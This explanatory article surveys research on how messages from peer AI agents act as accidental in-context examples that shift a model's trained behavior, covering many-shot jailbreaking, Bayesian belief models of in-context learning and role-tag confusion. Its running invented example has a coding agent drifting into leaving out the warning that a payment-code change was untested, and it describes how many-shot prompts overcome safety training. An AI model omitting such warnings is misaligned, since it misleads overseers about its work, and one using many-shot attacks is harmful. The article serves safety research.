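# When messages from other AI agents act as examples and change a model's behavior

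## What agents write into each other's prompts

A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text. An agent is a language model that acts over many steps with tools, memory or messages. In a multi-agent system, several agents work on one job and exchange text. At any moment a model can draw only on its prompt and its weights (the numbers that training sets), so anything one agent passes to another must go through the recipient's prompt. A peer message is text that one agent wrote and that ended up in another agent's prompt.

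Language models copy patterns from examples in their prompts. Developers have relied on this since 2020, and they usually pick the examples with care. But agents write messages to each other to report progress or hand over work, and these pile up in the prompt without anyone selecting them as examples. A model might still treat some of them as examples of how to respond, and stop behaving as its developer trained it to.

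### Prompts and role tags

Each call to a language model is independent of the others, so the software that runs an agent must include in every new prompt whatever the model needs to continue: instructions, the history so far, the results of actions, and entries from memory (Peleg Pelc, Kaminka and Goldberg, 2026, *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts*). An agent two hours into a job has no record of its earlier work except what the software includes in the prompt.

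Chat models receive this text in blocks labelled with role tags. Current systems use four tags: system for the developer's standing instructions, user for input from outside, tool for what a search or program returned, and assistant for the model's own earlier output. According to OpenAI's developer documentation page *Create a conversation*, system instructions take precedence over the user's, and an assistant message is presumed to be something the model generated earlier. But a developer can open a conversation with ready-made assistant messages from any source.

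### In-context learning and trained behavior

In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, could perform language tasks it hadn't been specially trained for when its prompt included a few worked examples. It sometimes did about as well as systems trained on thousands of examples. Researchers call this in-context learning, which means that a model adjusts to patterns in its prompt without any change to its weights. A demonstration is text in the prompt that the model treats as an example of how to respond, whether or not anyone meant it as one. A demonstration is also called a shot, which is why GPT-3's results with a few examples are known as "few-shot" results.

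OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict text. Developers now add a second stage, post-training, in which they reinforce some replies over others until the model answers questions, declines certain requests and admits what it has not checked. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the core of that document as a "chain of command" for deciding which instructions apply in a given situation. A model may not behave as its developer intends, so the baseline has to be its measured behavior. Trained behavior therefore means what the model does in a situation when its prompt contains no peer messages.

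### Four routes into the prompt

In the simplest case, one agent writes to another under the user tag. In coding tools such as OpenCode, an agent can start a second agent to do part of a job, and the second agent receives the request as user input. The user, as Peleg Pelc and colleagues put it, "happens to be an agent". Agents can also write to peers they did not start. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature of the company's coding tool in which a lead session starts several teammates, each with a mailbox file on disk where the others leave messages. Teammates run on the lead's model by default, so the members of a team may all be copies of one model.

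When one agent calls another for help, the helper's answer usually comes back as a tool result, much as a search engine's would. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends this arrangement when a manager agent should keep control of the final reply. The caller sees only the result, not the work behind it, so less text from other agents enters its prompt.

A handover passes on far more text. OpenAI's *Handoffs*, a guide to the company's toolkit for building agents, describes a triage agent that can pass a customer's conversation to a refund agent. The refund agent sees the entire previous conversation unless the developer sets a filter, so words the first agent produced under the assistant tag can reach the second as if they were its own past speech. A demonstration in the model's own turns is an own-voice example. In November 2025 OpenAI added a setting to the toolkit that combines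 the earlier conversation into a single assistant message, which opens by saying it is a record of the conversation so far. This message has the model's own tag, but a label inside it attributes the words to other speakers.

Shared memory is the slowest route. Agents write notes or records of finished runs into a common store, and the software later looks up entries that seem relevant and pastes them into some agent's prompt, perhaps long after the agent that wrote them has stopped. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes two ways a stored mistake can do damage. It can affect a later run (propagation), and that run can then produce a new memory entry influenced by the mistake (reproduction).

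Peleg Pelc and colleagues describe each part of a simple multi-agent prompt, which gives an idea of how much of the text peers may account for. The developer's fixed instructions are in one system message, and everything else is in a single user message. The user message starts with the agent's last 50 actions, their results, and its inventory. It then lists every other agent in view, with a name, a description, and whatever the prompted agent's memory contains about it. If a conversation is under way, the prompt then includes every turn with its speaker's name, and ends with the available actions and an instruction to continue talking.

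The layout caps the action history at 50 steps but doesn't cap the conversation, so the peers' share of the prompt grows for as long as the agents talk. The peers' lines, the agent's own past lines and the log of its actions are all under the user tag, so only the speakers' names show who said what. This is a schematic, and the proportions in a real system depend on how much its agents talk.

It is not certain that these layout choices matter. Peleg Pelc and colleagues tested GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, on tool-use tasks with its history arranged in seven ways, and its success rate on the reasoning tasks ranged from 72.8% to 77.5%. Stronger models such as GPT-5 were largely insensitive to the arrangement. The researchers suspect that the differences would reappear in long, realistic tasks, which is reasonable, but they did not test any.

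### Agent transcripts as deliberate examples

Developers already show agents transcripts of earlier agent runs because this improves their performance. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated apps for tasks such as sending emails and making payments. They had the model attempt practice tasks, kept the transcripts that passed an automatic check, and placed one or two in the prompt before each new task.

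| Transcripts in the prompt | Tasks completed | Tasks completed reliably over several runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 22.0% |
| One, written by a person | 50.6% | 40.5% |
| One of the model's own, picked at random | 58.9% | 43.5% |
| One of the model's own, from the most similar task | 64.0% | 57.1% |
| Two of the model's own, chosen to complement each other | 65.8% | 61.3% |

Even a random transcript from the model worked better than the one a person had written for the purpose. GPT-4o's transcripts also improved the performance of the smaller GPT-4o-mini, so a transcript can help a model other than the one that wrote it. Gupta and colleagues also tried snippets of one or two steps. They chose snippets whose reasoning resembled the agent's latest thought and placed them at the very end of the prompt. These snippets, which are much closer in length to an ordinary peer message, generally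 helped, though less than whole transcripts did.

Part of the gain must come from what a transcript reveals about how the apps' interfaces work, which an agent can use without imitating anyone. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied copying more directly. They gave agents a memory of past runs and retrieved the ones most similar to each new task as demonstrations. The more similar the new task was to the stored task, the more similar the new output was to the stored output, a pattern they call experience-following. Similar tasks often have similar right answers, so this correlation alone doesn't prove that the agents were copying.

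Xiong and colleagues tested an agent built on GPT-4o-mini on a driving task. With a fixed memory of 180 correct examples, it succeeded in 40.5% of cases. When they let it store every run it made, including faulty ones, success fell to 32.5%. Success rose to 50.9% when they admitted only runs that matched the known answers closely enough.

Storing only successful runs can still let in bad examples. Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025) did this in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, and their agent's success rate on ALFWorld, a text-based world of objects to find and move, rose from 73% to 89%. But some of the stored transcripts led to failures when the agent retrieved them, because those runs had succeeded despite a decision that was harmful to repeat. Sarukkai and colleagues therefore scored each transcript by how later tasks turned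 out when the agent had retrieved it. Combining these scores with selection among whole collections of transcripts raised the rate to 93%. They also found that collections built by the same procedure varied noticeably in quality, partly because early examples steered the runs that supplied later ones. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, likewise describes agents as strongly inclined to follow successful transcripts and prone to errors when the context changes even slightly.

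The case of a successful run that contains a bad decision is closest to what might happen among peer agents. The recorded outcome is fine, but a habit within the run does harm elsewhere. In all these experiments, however, developers put the transcripts where examples belong, and the rest of the prompt invited the model to follow them. A status note, by contrast, comes unrequested from another speaker and often concerns an unrelated job. The experiments make it plausible that such notes act as accidental demonstrations, but they don't show that this happens.

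### The hypothesis

A model with fixed weights assigns a probability to every possible action, given a prompt. Write *x* for a prompt that describes a situation and holds no peer messages, *b* for some way of acting, and *m*₁ to *m*ₙ for *n* peer messages that display *b*. Trained behavior is then P(*b* | *x*). The behavior shift is the change in how often the model acts in that way once the messages are there:

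Δ(*n*) = P(*b* | *x*, *m*₁, …, *m*ₙ) − P(*b* | *x*)

The hypothesis is that Δ is above zero in ordinary multi-agent work, and that this is because the model treats the messages as demonstrations of *b*. The cause is much harder to establish than the effect, because a peer message can also change what an agent does by giving it a fact or an instruction, or through conformity, in which the agent adopts a view or action because others have adopted it, regardless of their reasons.

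The messages change the agent's behavior by changing its input, while its weights stay the same. If someone removes the messages from the prompt, the trained behavior should return, unless the agent has already written in the new manner into its own history or a shared memory. Because the shift depends on the messages, a developer who evaluates the agent only on clean prompts can easily miss it. That evaluation measures P(*b* | *x*) and gives no information about Δ.

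### A coding team

In an invented example, a team of coding agents reports in a shared channel, much like the workspaces for people and agents that Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes. One agent has been trained to add a warning for the others when it finishes a change without testing it. Its peers spend the morning on trivial jobs, such as correcting the spelling in a comment, and post "Done, works" after each one. Every note is true, and jobs this small don't need a longer one. After forty of these notes, the first agent finishes changing the code that charges customers' cards but doesn't run the tests. It posts a short note in the same style and leaves out the warning.

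Suppose the agent omits the warning in 5% of runs on this job when the channel is empty and in 40% after the forty notes, a behavior shift of 35 percentage points. The notes fit two rules equally well, "be brief when the job is trivial" and "be brief", but only the first is consistent with the agent's training. The hypothesis is that the forty notes push the model toward the second. But the agent might instead have inferred that somebody else on the team tests everything, in which case the notes acted as (mistaken) information rather than as examples. Since the agent omits the warning in both cases, only an experiment can show which explanation is right.

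Such notes look benign because each one, read alone, is true, breaks no rule and contains no instruction. A chain of command ranks instructions, so it gives little guidance about these notes, and there are no grounds for a filter that reads messages one at a time to block them. Their effect is accidental because nobody wrote or arranged them to change the reader's behavior. In many-shot jailbreaking, by contrast, an attacker fills a prompt with invented dialogues in which a model complies with harmful requests. The accidental effect can still be foreseeable, since whoever runs the team can count how many such notes its agents post in a day.

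## How examples in a prompt change behavior, and how many it takes

In the invented coding team, forty short notes changed how one agent reported its work. Whether four would have been enough, or it would really take four hundred, depends on how quickly the effect grows as examples are added. Researchers have measured this mostly with examples they wrote into the prompt themselves. On easy tasks, the first few examples make most of the difference. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), accuracy on short word tasks such as antonyms and capital cities rose from 42.4% with one example to 77.7% with four. It reached 89.3% with sixteen examples and only 89.6% with thirty-two.

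Examples of capital cities only show the model what the user wants, and nothing in its post-training conflicts with that. The notes in the coding team do conflict with something the agent learned in training. The best-known measurements for cases like this come from research on attacks.

### Many-shot jailbreaking

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues measured how many examples it takes to overcome a model's training, using models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral. Against Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, five invented dialogues did not work at all, while 256 worked consistently. On yes/no questions about malign personality traits, about 128 examples were enough for every model they tested.

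They also recorded the probability that a model assigned to a harmful response, which they could measure even when it was far too small to show up in sampled answers. The average negative logarithm of this probability followed a power law in the number of examples, *n*:

−E[log P(harmful response | *n* examples)] = C·*n*^(−*s*) + K

The left side is 0 when the model is certain to give the response, and it grows as the response becomes less likely. C sets the height of the curve, *s* sets how steeply it falls, and K is whatever remains after any number of examples. (The paper uses a different letter for *s*.)

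With the invented values C = 8, *s* = 0.5 and K = 0, the probability of the response is 0.03% after one example, 1.8% after four, 14% after 16, 37% after 64 and 61% after 256. The formula has no threshold, so the attack seems to switch on at some point only because 0.03% and 1.8% both look like failure in a test of a few dozen attempts.

Anil and colleagues then tracked how the curve changed as a model went through ordinary alignment training, both supervised training on good answers and reinforcement learning. Training raised C but hardly changed *s*. In the invented case, doubling C to 16 cuts the probability after one example from about one in 3,000 to about one in nine million. But with four times as many examples, the model still reaches every later probability in the list. A developer who tested only short prompts would therefore overestimate the gain in safety.

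Anthropic's summary of its research, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), says that training on the attack itself also only delayed it. However, *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) reports flattening the slope on a small Llama model.

The same kind of law held for harmless tasks, such as trivia and commonsense questions. Anil and colleagues took this as some evidence that the attack works through ordinary in-context learning. If so, it would be hard to remove the attack without damaging in-context learning. The result on harmless tasks is also the main reason a study of attacks is relevant to agents that nobody is attacking. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models tended to have a larger *s* and so needed fewer examples.

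A drawback of using the law to predict behavior is that it describes the probability of particular harmful responses, word for word. An agent can leave out a warning in countless different wordings, so it could often do so even if the probability of any one wording is tiny.

### Examples as evidence

A power law describes the curve but doesn't explain it. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) derived a curve from the assumption that models approximate Bayesian inference. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability, called the prior, for each possible explanation of what it observes. After each observation, it raises the probabilities of the explanations that predicted it well and lowers the others.

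In the simplest version, two tasks compete: answering as the examples show, and answering in some other way. After *n* examples, the odds in favor of the demonstrated task are

odds(*n*) = (ρ₊/ρ₋) × (P₊/P₋)^(κ*n*)

Here ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the prior probabilities of the demonstrated task and its rival, P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities that each task gives to a demonstrated answer, and κ is a fitted measure of how efficiently the model uses each example. If the demonstrated task has a prior of 1%, each example is twice as likely under it as under its rival, and κ is 1, the odds start at 1 to 99 and double with every example, so the demonstrated task becomes more likely than its rival after seven examples.

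The formula separates two possible effects of post-training, lowering the prior of an unwanted behavior and damaging the model's knowledge of how to carry it out. If post-training lowers only the prior, enough examples can always offset the reduction.

Arora and colleagues tested this on small models trained from scratch on text from five artificial sources. They then trained each model further on one source and checked how readily examples from the other four brought the suppressed behavior back. Modest amounts of this supervised training changed the prior a lot but the model's knowledge of each source only a little. Larger models needed more training before the prior changed. They also tested direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor one response over another. It changed more of what the models knew and distorted the curves so much that every formula fit them worse.

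They also compared Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, before and after instruction tuning. The tuned version had a lower prior for unsafe behaviors, but with enough examples, the estimated probability of the unsafe task approached its ceiling in both versions.

It is less clear that the models are doing Bayesian inference. Arora and colleagues fitted several formulas to the first 5% of each curve from the artificial data and used them to predict the rest. The Bayesian formula had the smallest error (0.049, against 0.062 for the power law). On seven real models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the average errors of all four formulas were between 0.160 and 0.168, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers therefore say only that real behavior is compatible with a Bayesian reading. This justifies using the prior and the evidence as two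 separate quantities, but we can infer little from the fit about what the network computes.

### The belief model

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) combined the Bayesian account with the power law's diminishing returns in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. Their formula predicts how often a model acts in a given way, which someone responsible for a team of agents needs to know. They call the model's probability for the demonstrated behavior its "belief" in that behavior.

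The derivation is simplest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is a probability. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 2% has −3.9, and 98% has +3.9. Before the model sees any examples, the log-odds of the demonstrated behavior start at *b*, the prior, which corresponds to trained behavior. An agent that shows the behavior 2% of the time without examples has *b* = −3.9.

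By Bayes' rule, each example adds to the log-odds of the demonstrated behavior an amount that depends on how much better the example fits that behavior than the alternative. If all N examples fit equally well, the total grows in proportion to N. Real models respond less than this to later examples, so Bigelow and colleagues weight the *n*th example in proportion to *n*^(−α), where α, the evidence discount, lies between 0 and 1. The N examples then contribute roughly γN^(1−α) in total, where γ, the strength of the evidence, absorbs the constants, including the factor 1/(1−α).

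The remaining term covers activation steering, a way of changing behavior without changing the prompt. An experimenter adds a fixed list of numbers (a vector) to the network's internal activity while it processes text. If *m* is the strength of the steering and *a* is the model's sensitivity to it, steering adds *a*·*m*. The full model is

log-odds = *b* + γN^(1−α) + *a*·*m*

P = 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds))

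In these formulas, *b* is a number and *m* is a steering strength. They are unrelated to the behavior *b* and the messages *m*₁ to *m*ₙ in the definition of behavior shift. Without steering, *m* is 0, and the behavior shift after N examples is P with N examples minus P with no examples.

The crossing point is the number of demonstrations at which the demonstrated behavior becomes more likely than the trained one. The log-odds are then 0, so

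N* = [−(*b* + *a*·*m*)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

The probability follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against N^(1−α). Far below the crossing point, another example barely changes the probability. Near the crossing point, the same increase in log-odds changes it a lot, and above that the curve levels off. An agent can therefore seem unaffected by the first several examples and then change quickly, even though every example added evidence.

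The discount is the weakest step in the derivation. Bigelow and colleagues took its form from the measured power law, and Bayes' rule doesn't require it. A learner that treated every example as independent evidence of equal strength would have α = 0. So the model explains why the prior and the number of examples should matter, but the exact shape of the curve comes from data.

### How well it fits

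Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether they would say a given statement. Five sets of 1,000 questions represented personas that the models rarely adopt by default, such as a psychopath or someone who believes life has no meaning.

The prompt contained between 0 and 128 own-voice examples, which were earlier exchanges in which the assistant had answered as the persona would. The persona's answer was yes for half of the statements and no for the other half, so a model could not imitate the persona by always repeating one word. For each number of examples and each steering strength, the researchers drew 100 random sequences and averaged the probabilities of the persona's answer.

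For Llama-3.1-8B, predictions on held-out data correlated with the measured probabilities at *r* = 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Predicted and measured crossing points correlated at 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.97 for Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen. In a further test with the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, the formula fitted equally well (0.98), but the model began to match the persona after only a few examples.

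These fits are impressive, but the held-out data came from the same model and persona as the fitted data. The researchers fitted the four numbers *a*, *b*, γ and α to results at some steering strengths, then predicted the results at the others. This doesn't show that anyone could predict the crossing point of a new behavior from its baseline alone, since γ and α have to come from measurements with examples in the prompt. Bigelow and colleagues had also picked personas that the models learn quickly, so that the whole curve would fit within 128 examples.

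The formula was also tested on other material. It fitted less well (0.87) for traits that the models already tend to show, such as an interest in science.

### The coding team, with numbers

The formula makes it possible to ask how much a safer baseline helps. Suppose that the coding agent omits its warning in 2% of runs when the channel is empty, and that its peers' notes count as full examples of omitting it. Let γ be 0.5 and α be 0.3. Both values are illustrative, and no experiment has measured them for a team like this. Then *b* is −3.9, and the crossing point is

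N* = (3.9/0.5)^(1/0.7) ≈ 19

Now suppose further training makes the agent omit the warning a tenth as often, in 0.2% of runs. The starting log-odds fall to −6.2, and the crossing point rises to about 37.

| Notes in the channel | Omits warning, 2% baseline | Omits warning, 0.2% baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 9% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 20% | 2.4% |
| 20 | 54% | 11% |
| 40 | 94% | 60% |
| 80 | 99.9% | 99% |

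Lowering the baseline tenfold, to 0.2%, only doubles the number of notes needed. Lowering it tenfold again, to 0.02%, would raise the crossing point to about 57 notes. Each tenfold reduction subtracts about 2.3 from the starting log-odds, and with these values it takes around twenty more notes to make up for that. In a team that posts forty notes a morning, the agent with the 0.2% baseline would cross within one morning.

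The safer agent still omits the warning less often at every number of notes in the table. After ten notes, it omits the warning in 2.4% of runs, compared with 20% for the other agent. If the software cleared the channel after every ten notes, the extra training would have been well worth doing. But when the channel only grows, the training mostly delays the rise in omissions.

The number of notes needed depends heavily on γ and α. Without any evidence discount (α = 0), the agent with the 2% baseline would cross after eight notes. With α = 0.5, it would take about 61. At the original α of 0.3, the fortieth note adds roughly a quarter as much to the log-odds as the first. Steering is a term in the same sum, so if an operator steered the model against omitting the warning by 1 unit of log-odds, the 2% agent would cross after 26 notes instead of 19.

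### Inside the network

Researchers have also found parts of the network that help produce this behavior. Components called attention heads bring information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes induction heads, which are attention heads that complete repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B.

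Two heads in different layers do this together. At each position, the earlier head records which token (a word or piece of a word) came just before. The later head finds a position whose preceding token matches the current one and copies the token there. This works even for sequences that never occurred in training. In principle, it could help an agent repeat the words "Done, works" at the point where its peers' notes had them.

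Word-for-word copying can't explain how an agent applies a demonstrated habit to a new situation. The 2022 paper argues that induction heads also play a major part in in-context learning in general. The circuits in large models were too complicated to trace directly, so the researchers identified induction heads by their copying behavior and then looked for signs of a wider role. The evidence for large models is therefore less direct than for small ones.

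Other heads seem to represent the task itself. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified a small set of heads whose combined output, a function vector, represents the relationship in the examples, such as that between a country and its capital. Adding this vector to the network's activity can make the model perform the task without any examples in the prompt. In GPT-J, an openly available model, these heads attended most strongly to the answers in the examples. Some were also induction heads, but others did not show the induction pattern on repeated random tokens. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) likewise found that the two kinds of head were distinct but correlated, in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

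A function vector is similar to a steering vector, which Bigelow and colleagues made by averaging a model's internal activity on one set of inputs and subtracting the average on a contrasting set. In their formula, the effects of examples and steering on the log-odds add together, so either can replace the other. With *a* set to 1 and the values from the coding team, twenty notes have the same effect as steering with a strength of about 4.1. The models' measured behavior followed this additive pattern over a moderate range of steering strengths, but beyond that range their answers moved toward chance.

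This equivalence in behavior doesn't prove that examples and steering work through the same internal process. Steering had no clear effect on another small model, Phi-4-mini. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) does offer some evidence about what examples change internally. Harmful examples moved the internal representation of the final request away from the region associated with refusal, by an amount that depended on the number of examples. The paper compares this to a small amount of fine-tuning.

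It is not yet clear whether a model weighs evidence about an underlying rule or just copies recent text. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) applies the belief model to a task in which a language model must infer the structure of a graph, a network of connected points, from a sequence in its prompt. It proposes that *b* depends on how complex a hypothesis is, so that a model would need more evidence for a complicated rule than for a simple one. If this also holds for agents, it would be a problem for the coding team, because the notes fit both "be brief" and "be brief when the job is trivial", and a model would need less evidence to adopt the first, simpler rule.

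### Format and correct answers

Even correct examples may have unwanted effects, because a model can pick up other features of them, such as their format. In the influential paper *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), researchers replaced the correct labels in worked examples of classification and multiple-choice tasks with random ones. Performance dropped only marginally, and this result was consistent across 12 models, including GPT-3. Format was among the features that contributed more to performance than correct labels did. Models with extra training for in-context learning relied almost exclusively on simpler features like format, and hardly at all on which answer went with which input.

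Later work has narrowed this finding. Dai and Patel (2026) report in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* that a follow-up study, also from 2022, showed that correct labels can matter substantially, depending on the model's size and the prompt's design. Bigelow and colleagues tested consistently wrong labels by permuting "positive", "neutral" and "negative" in a set of financial sentences. The model learned the new labels but needed substantially more examples than it did for the personas.

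The results are compatible because only the permuted labels contain a rule to learn. When the labels are random, a model that recognizes the task can ignore them and fall back on what it learned in training. The rule in the permuted labels contradicts that training, so the model needs more evidence before following it. In terms of the belief model, this could mean a lower *b*, a smaller γ, or both.

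Checking whether a peer message is true therefore misses part of what an agent can learn from it as an example. Every "Done, works" note in the coding team is accurate, but an agent could pick up the format, two words with no mention of testing, whether or not the content is right. Content does matter in some cases, though. Dai and Patel found that models treat examples of answering harmless requests differently from examples of answering harmful ones, even though the assistant complies in both.

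### From these experiments to peer messages

In the experiments behind the belief model, each prompt presented a history in which the assistant itself had already answered as the persona would, up to 128 times. A peer's note usually arrives under the user tag or as a tool result, and the experiments did not test whether such a note counts as a full example, part of one or not at all. In the formula, a weaker example means a smaller γ. If γ in the coding team were 0.25 instead of 0.5, the agent with the 2% baseline would cross after about 50 notes instead of 19. The figures originally given for that team, 5% with an empty channel and 40% after forty notes, would correspond to a γ of about 0.19.

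How a text is presented can matter as much as the text itself. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the same eight pieces of harmful advice, either as earlier answers by an assistant or as documents to consult, and then asked it unrelated questions. The model gave misaligned answers 30 to 32 percentage points more often when the advice appeared as earlier answers.

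The effect of adding examples also differed from the belief model's prediction, which is an S-shaped curve that levels off without falling. With harmful financial advice, the effect on Gemini was strongest at two to eight examples and weakened in longer prompts because Gemini refused more often. A long run of harmful examples may make the attack easier to recognize. Notes like "Done, works" wouldn't give a model that reason for suspicion, but nobody has shown that their effect keeps growing as more are added.

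Every example in the persona experiments also supported the same behavior, whereas a real channel would contain some notes with warnings and others without. The general form of the belief model subtracts examples of the opposite behavior, so if ten of the forty notes included a warning, the agent with the 2% baseline would omit its own warning in about 36% of runs instead of 94%. Bigelow and colleagues did not test mixtures. The formula also leaves out the order of the examples, although Dai and Patel found that later ones had more influence.

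It is also unclear what counts as one example. The persona prompts had a different statement in every exchange, whereas notes in a busy channel may be nearly identical. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, put a question in a prompt and followed it with the same assertion repeated many times. Some answers changed almost immediately, some only after many repetitions, and others never. For an idealized network with unlimited context, they proved that the internal state settles at a limit that depends on the question, so extra copies eventually stop having any effect. Repeating an assertion about one question is different from repeating a habit across many jobs, but forty copies of "Done, works" may still influence a model considerably less than forty varied examples would.

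In the persona experiments, the examples and the final question also had the same form, and the model had only two possible answers. The coding agent, by contrast, reads notes about spelling corrections and then has to report, in any wording, on a change to the code that charges customers' cards. The notes count as evidence about what to do only if the agent treats the two situations as alike, and the formula assumes that it does.

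The numbers differ between models, and some models hardly respond. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, rarely complied with harmful requests in Dai and Patel's tests, even after 128 examples. Liu and colleagues found no difference between their two presentations in GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8. These tests used harmful content, which developers specifically train models to resist. Developers have less reason to train a model against copying a short, truthful status note, so a model that hardly responds to harmful examples may still copy harmless-looking ones.

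## Whether an example counts when another speaker gives it

In the coding team, an agent that omits its warning 2% of the time reaches the crossing point after about 19 notes if a colleague's note counts as a full example. The experiments behind the belief model don't show whether it does, because they used only own-voice examples. A model that discounts what others write might hardly respond to forty notes, while one that loses track of who wrote them might treat all forty as its own.

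### What role tags are for

A model receives its prompt as one stream of tokens, and the role tags are part of that stream. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), a model should respond to text under the user tag, use text under the tool tag without obeying it, and continue from text under the assistant tag as its own output. If this worked perfectly, a model would read "Done, works" from another agent as information about that agent's job, and the same words in its own turns as a record of how it reports.

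Nothing in the network enforces the convention, so models have to learn it from training data, and they can learn a different rule that fits the same data. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, to follow the system message and treat the user's message only as material to work on. The model then did much better on their tests, but its output stayed largely the same when they swapped the contents of the two messages. It had learned which kinds of task usually appear in a system message, and it followed those tasks in either message.

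Training on swapped examples reduced this problem, but the researchers then found that the model used another shortcut, giving priority to whatever came closest to the start of the prompt. In a simplified test, its success rate fell from 100% to below 50% when some general sentences came before the main instruction.

Training can weaken the distinction a model makes between speakers. In another of their tests, GPT-3.5 had rules about when to refuse a request, and the prompt contained an instruction to ignore those rules. The original model refused 100% of the time when that instruction came from the user and 74% of the time when it came from the system message. After training intended to teach it the ranking of roles, it refused 99.8% and 99.2% of the time, so it was more reliable overall but treated the two speakers almost identically.

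### Style and position

Ye and colleagues looked for the tags' effect on the network's internal activity. They wrapped each of several passages of ordinary web text in each of five tags in turn: system, user, tool, assistant, and a tag that reasoning models use for their private reasoning. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the tag from the internal activity. Since the words were the same under every tag, the probe could learn only from the tags' effect on that activity.

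The researchers applied the probe to a conversation about gardening with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. With the correct tags, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. With all the tags removed, the average was 83%. When they tagged the entire conversation as user text, the average was again 85%, and the probe gave the reasoning a 2% probability of being user text.

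Another test used messages from 200 real conversations in four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Text in the style of a user kept a 76–88% probability of being user text even under a tool tag. For the system role, position mattered as style did for the other roles. Tokens registered less as system text the further they were from the start of the prompt, and inserting system tags had no effect.

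In a team of copies of one model, every note is in the style of the model that reads it. These measurements suggest that such a note could register as the reader's own text even under a user or tool tag. However, Ye and colleagues did not test messages between agents or measure whether a model more readily copies text that registers as its own. A note like "Done, works" is also probably too short to have much style.

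### How models mark their own messages

In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (October 2026), Li, Li and colleagues removed style as a clue by using 150 short, neutral descriptions without "I" or "you". They placed each one in an assistant message, a user message and a system message. They counted any text in an assistant message as the model's own, even if the model hadn't written it.

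In 13 of 25 open-weight models, internal activity distinguished the assistant version from the other two. The researchers then asked each model who had written the message. Seven models identified the assistant version as their own, and all seven were among those 13. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for assistant messages and at most 0.07 for the other two versions.

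The mark seems to cause the recognition. In six of these models, Li and colleagues replaced the part of the internal activity that carried the mark with the values from when the same text came from a user. The models then almost never claimed the message as their own. The opposite edit made them claim a user's message more often, though the size of this effect varied a lot.

The mark also affected the models' next-word predictions when nobody asked about authorship. In the models that recognized their own messages, the gap in predictions between the assistant version and the others was typically about five times the gap between the user and system versions. This difference does not by itself show that the models are more likely to copy one speaker than another.

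These results seem to conflict with those of Ye and colleagues. Both studies tested gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, but the models recognized text as their own by its tag in one study, while the tag hardly mattered in the other. The likely explanation is that the neutral descriptions contained no cue except the tag, whereas reasoning and user messages have a recognizable style that can outweigh it. Ordinary peer messages probably fall somewhere in between.

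In the twelve models without a mark, the assistant version differed from the other two versions no more than those two differed from each other. Such a model probably could not discount a colleague's neutral note unless the words themselves named the speaker. Qwen3.8-27B has the mark, but Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-27B, which share its architecture, do not. Qwen3.8-27B's template normally puts an empty reasoning block before an earlier assistant message. When the researchers left this block out, the probability that the model claimed the message without reasoning first fell from 0.79 to 0.10.

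### The same content from the assistant or the user

The studies described above concern what a model represents. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) compares what models do when the same content comes from two different speakers. The term "pigeonholing" means that something in the prompt confines a model to a mistake or a narrow set of answers. The researchers tested 10 models on 10 tasks. In one version of each prompt, the assistant had given a certain answer in earlier turns and nobody had corrected it. In the other, the user suggested that answer, with words such as "I think the correct answer is".

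GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave their views on 56 controversial claims, such as that employers should be allowed to monitor employees. Without any view in the prompt, fewer than 5% of answers departed from a model's usual position. That share rose to 28% when the prompt included an invented earlier reply in which the assistant expressed the opposite view, and to 18% when the user expressed it instead.

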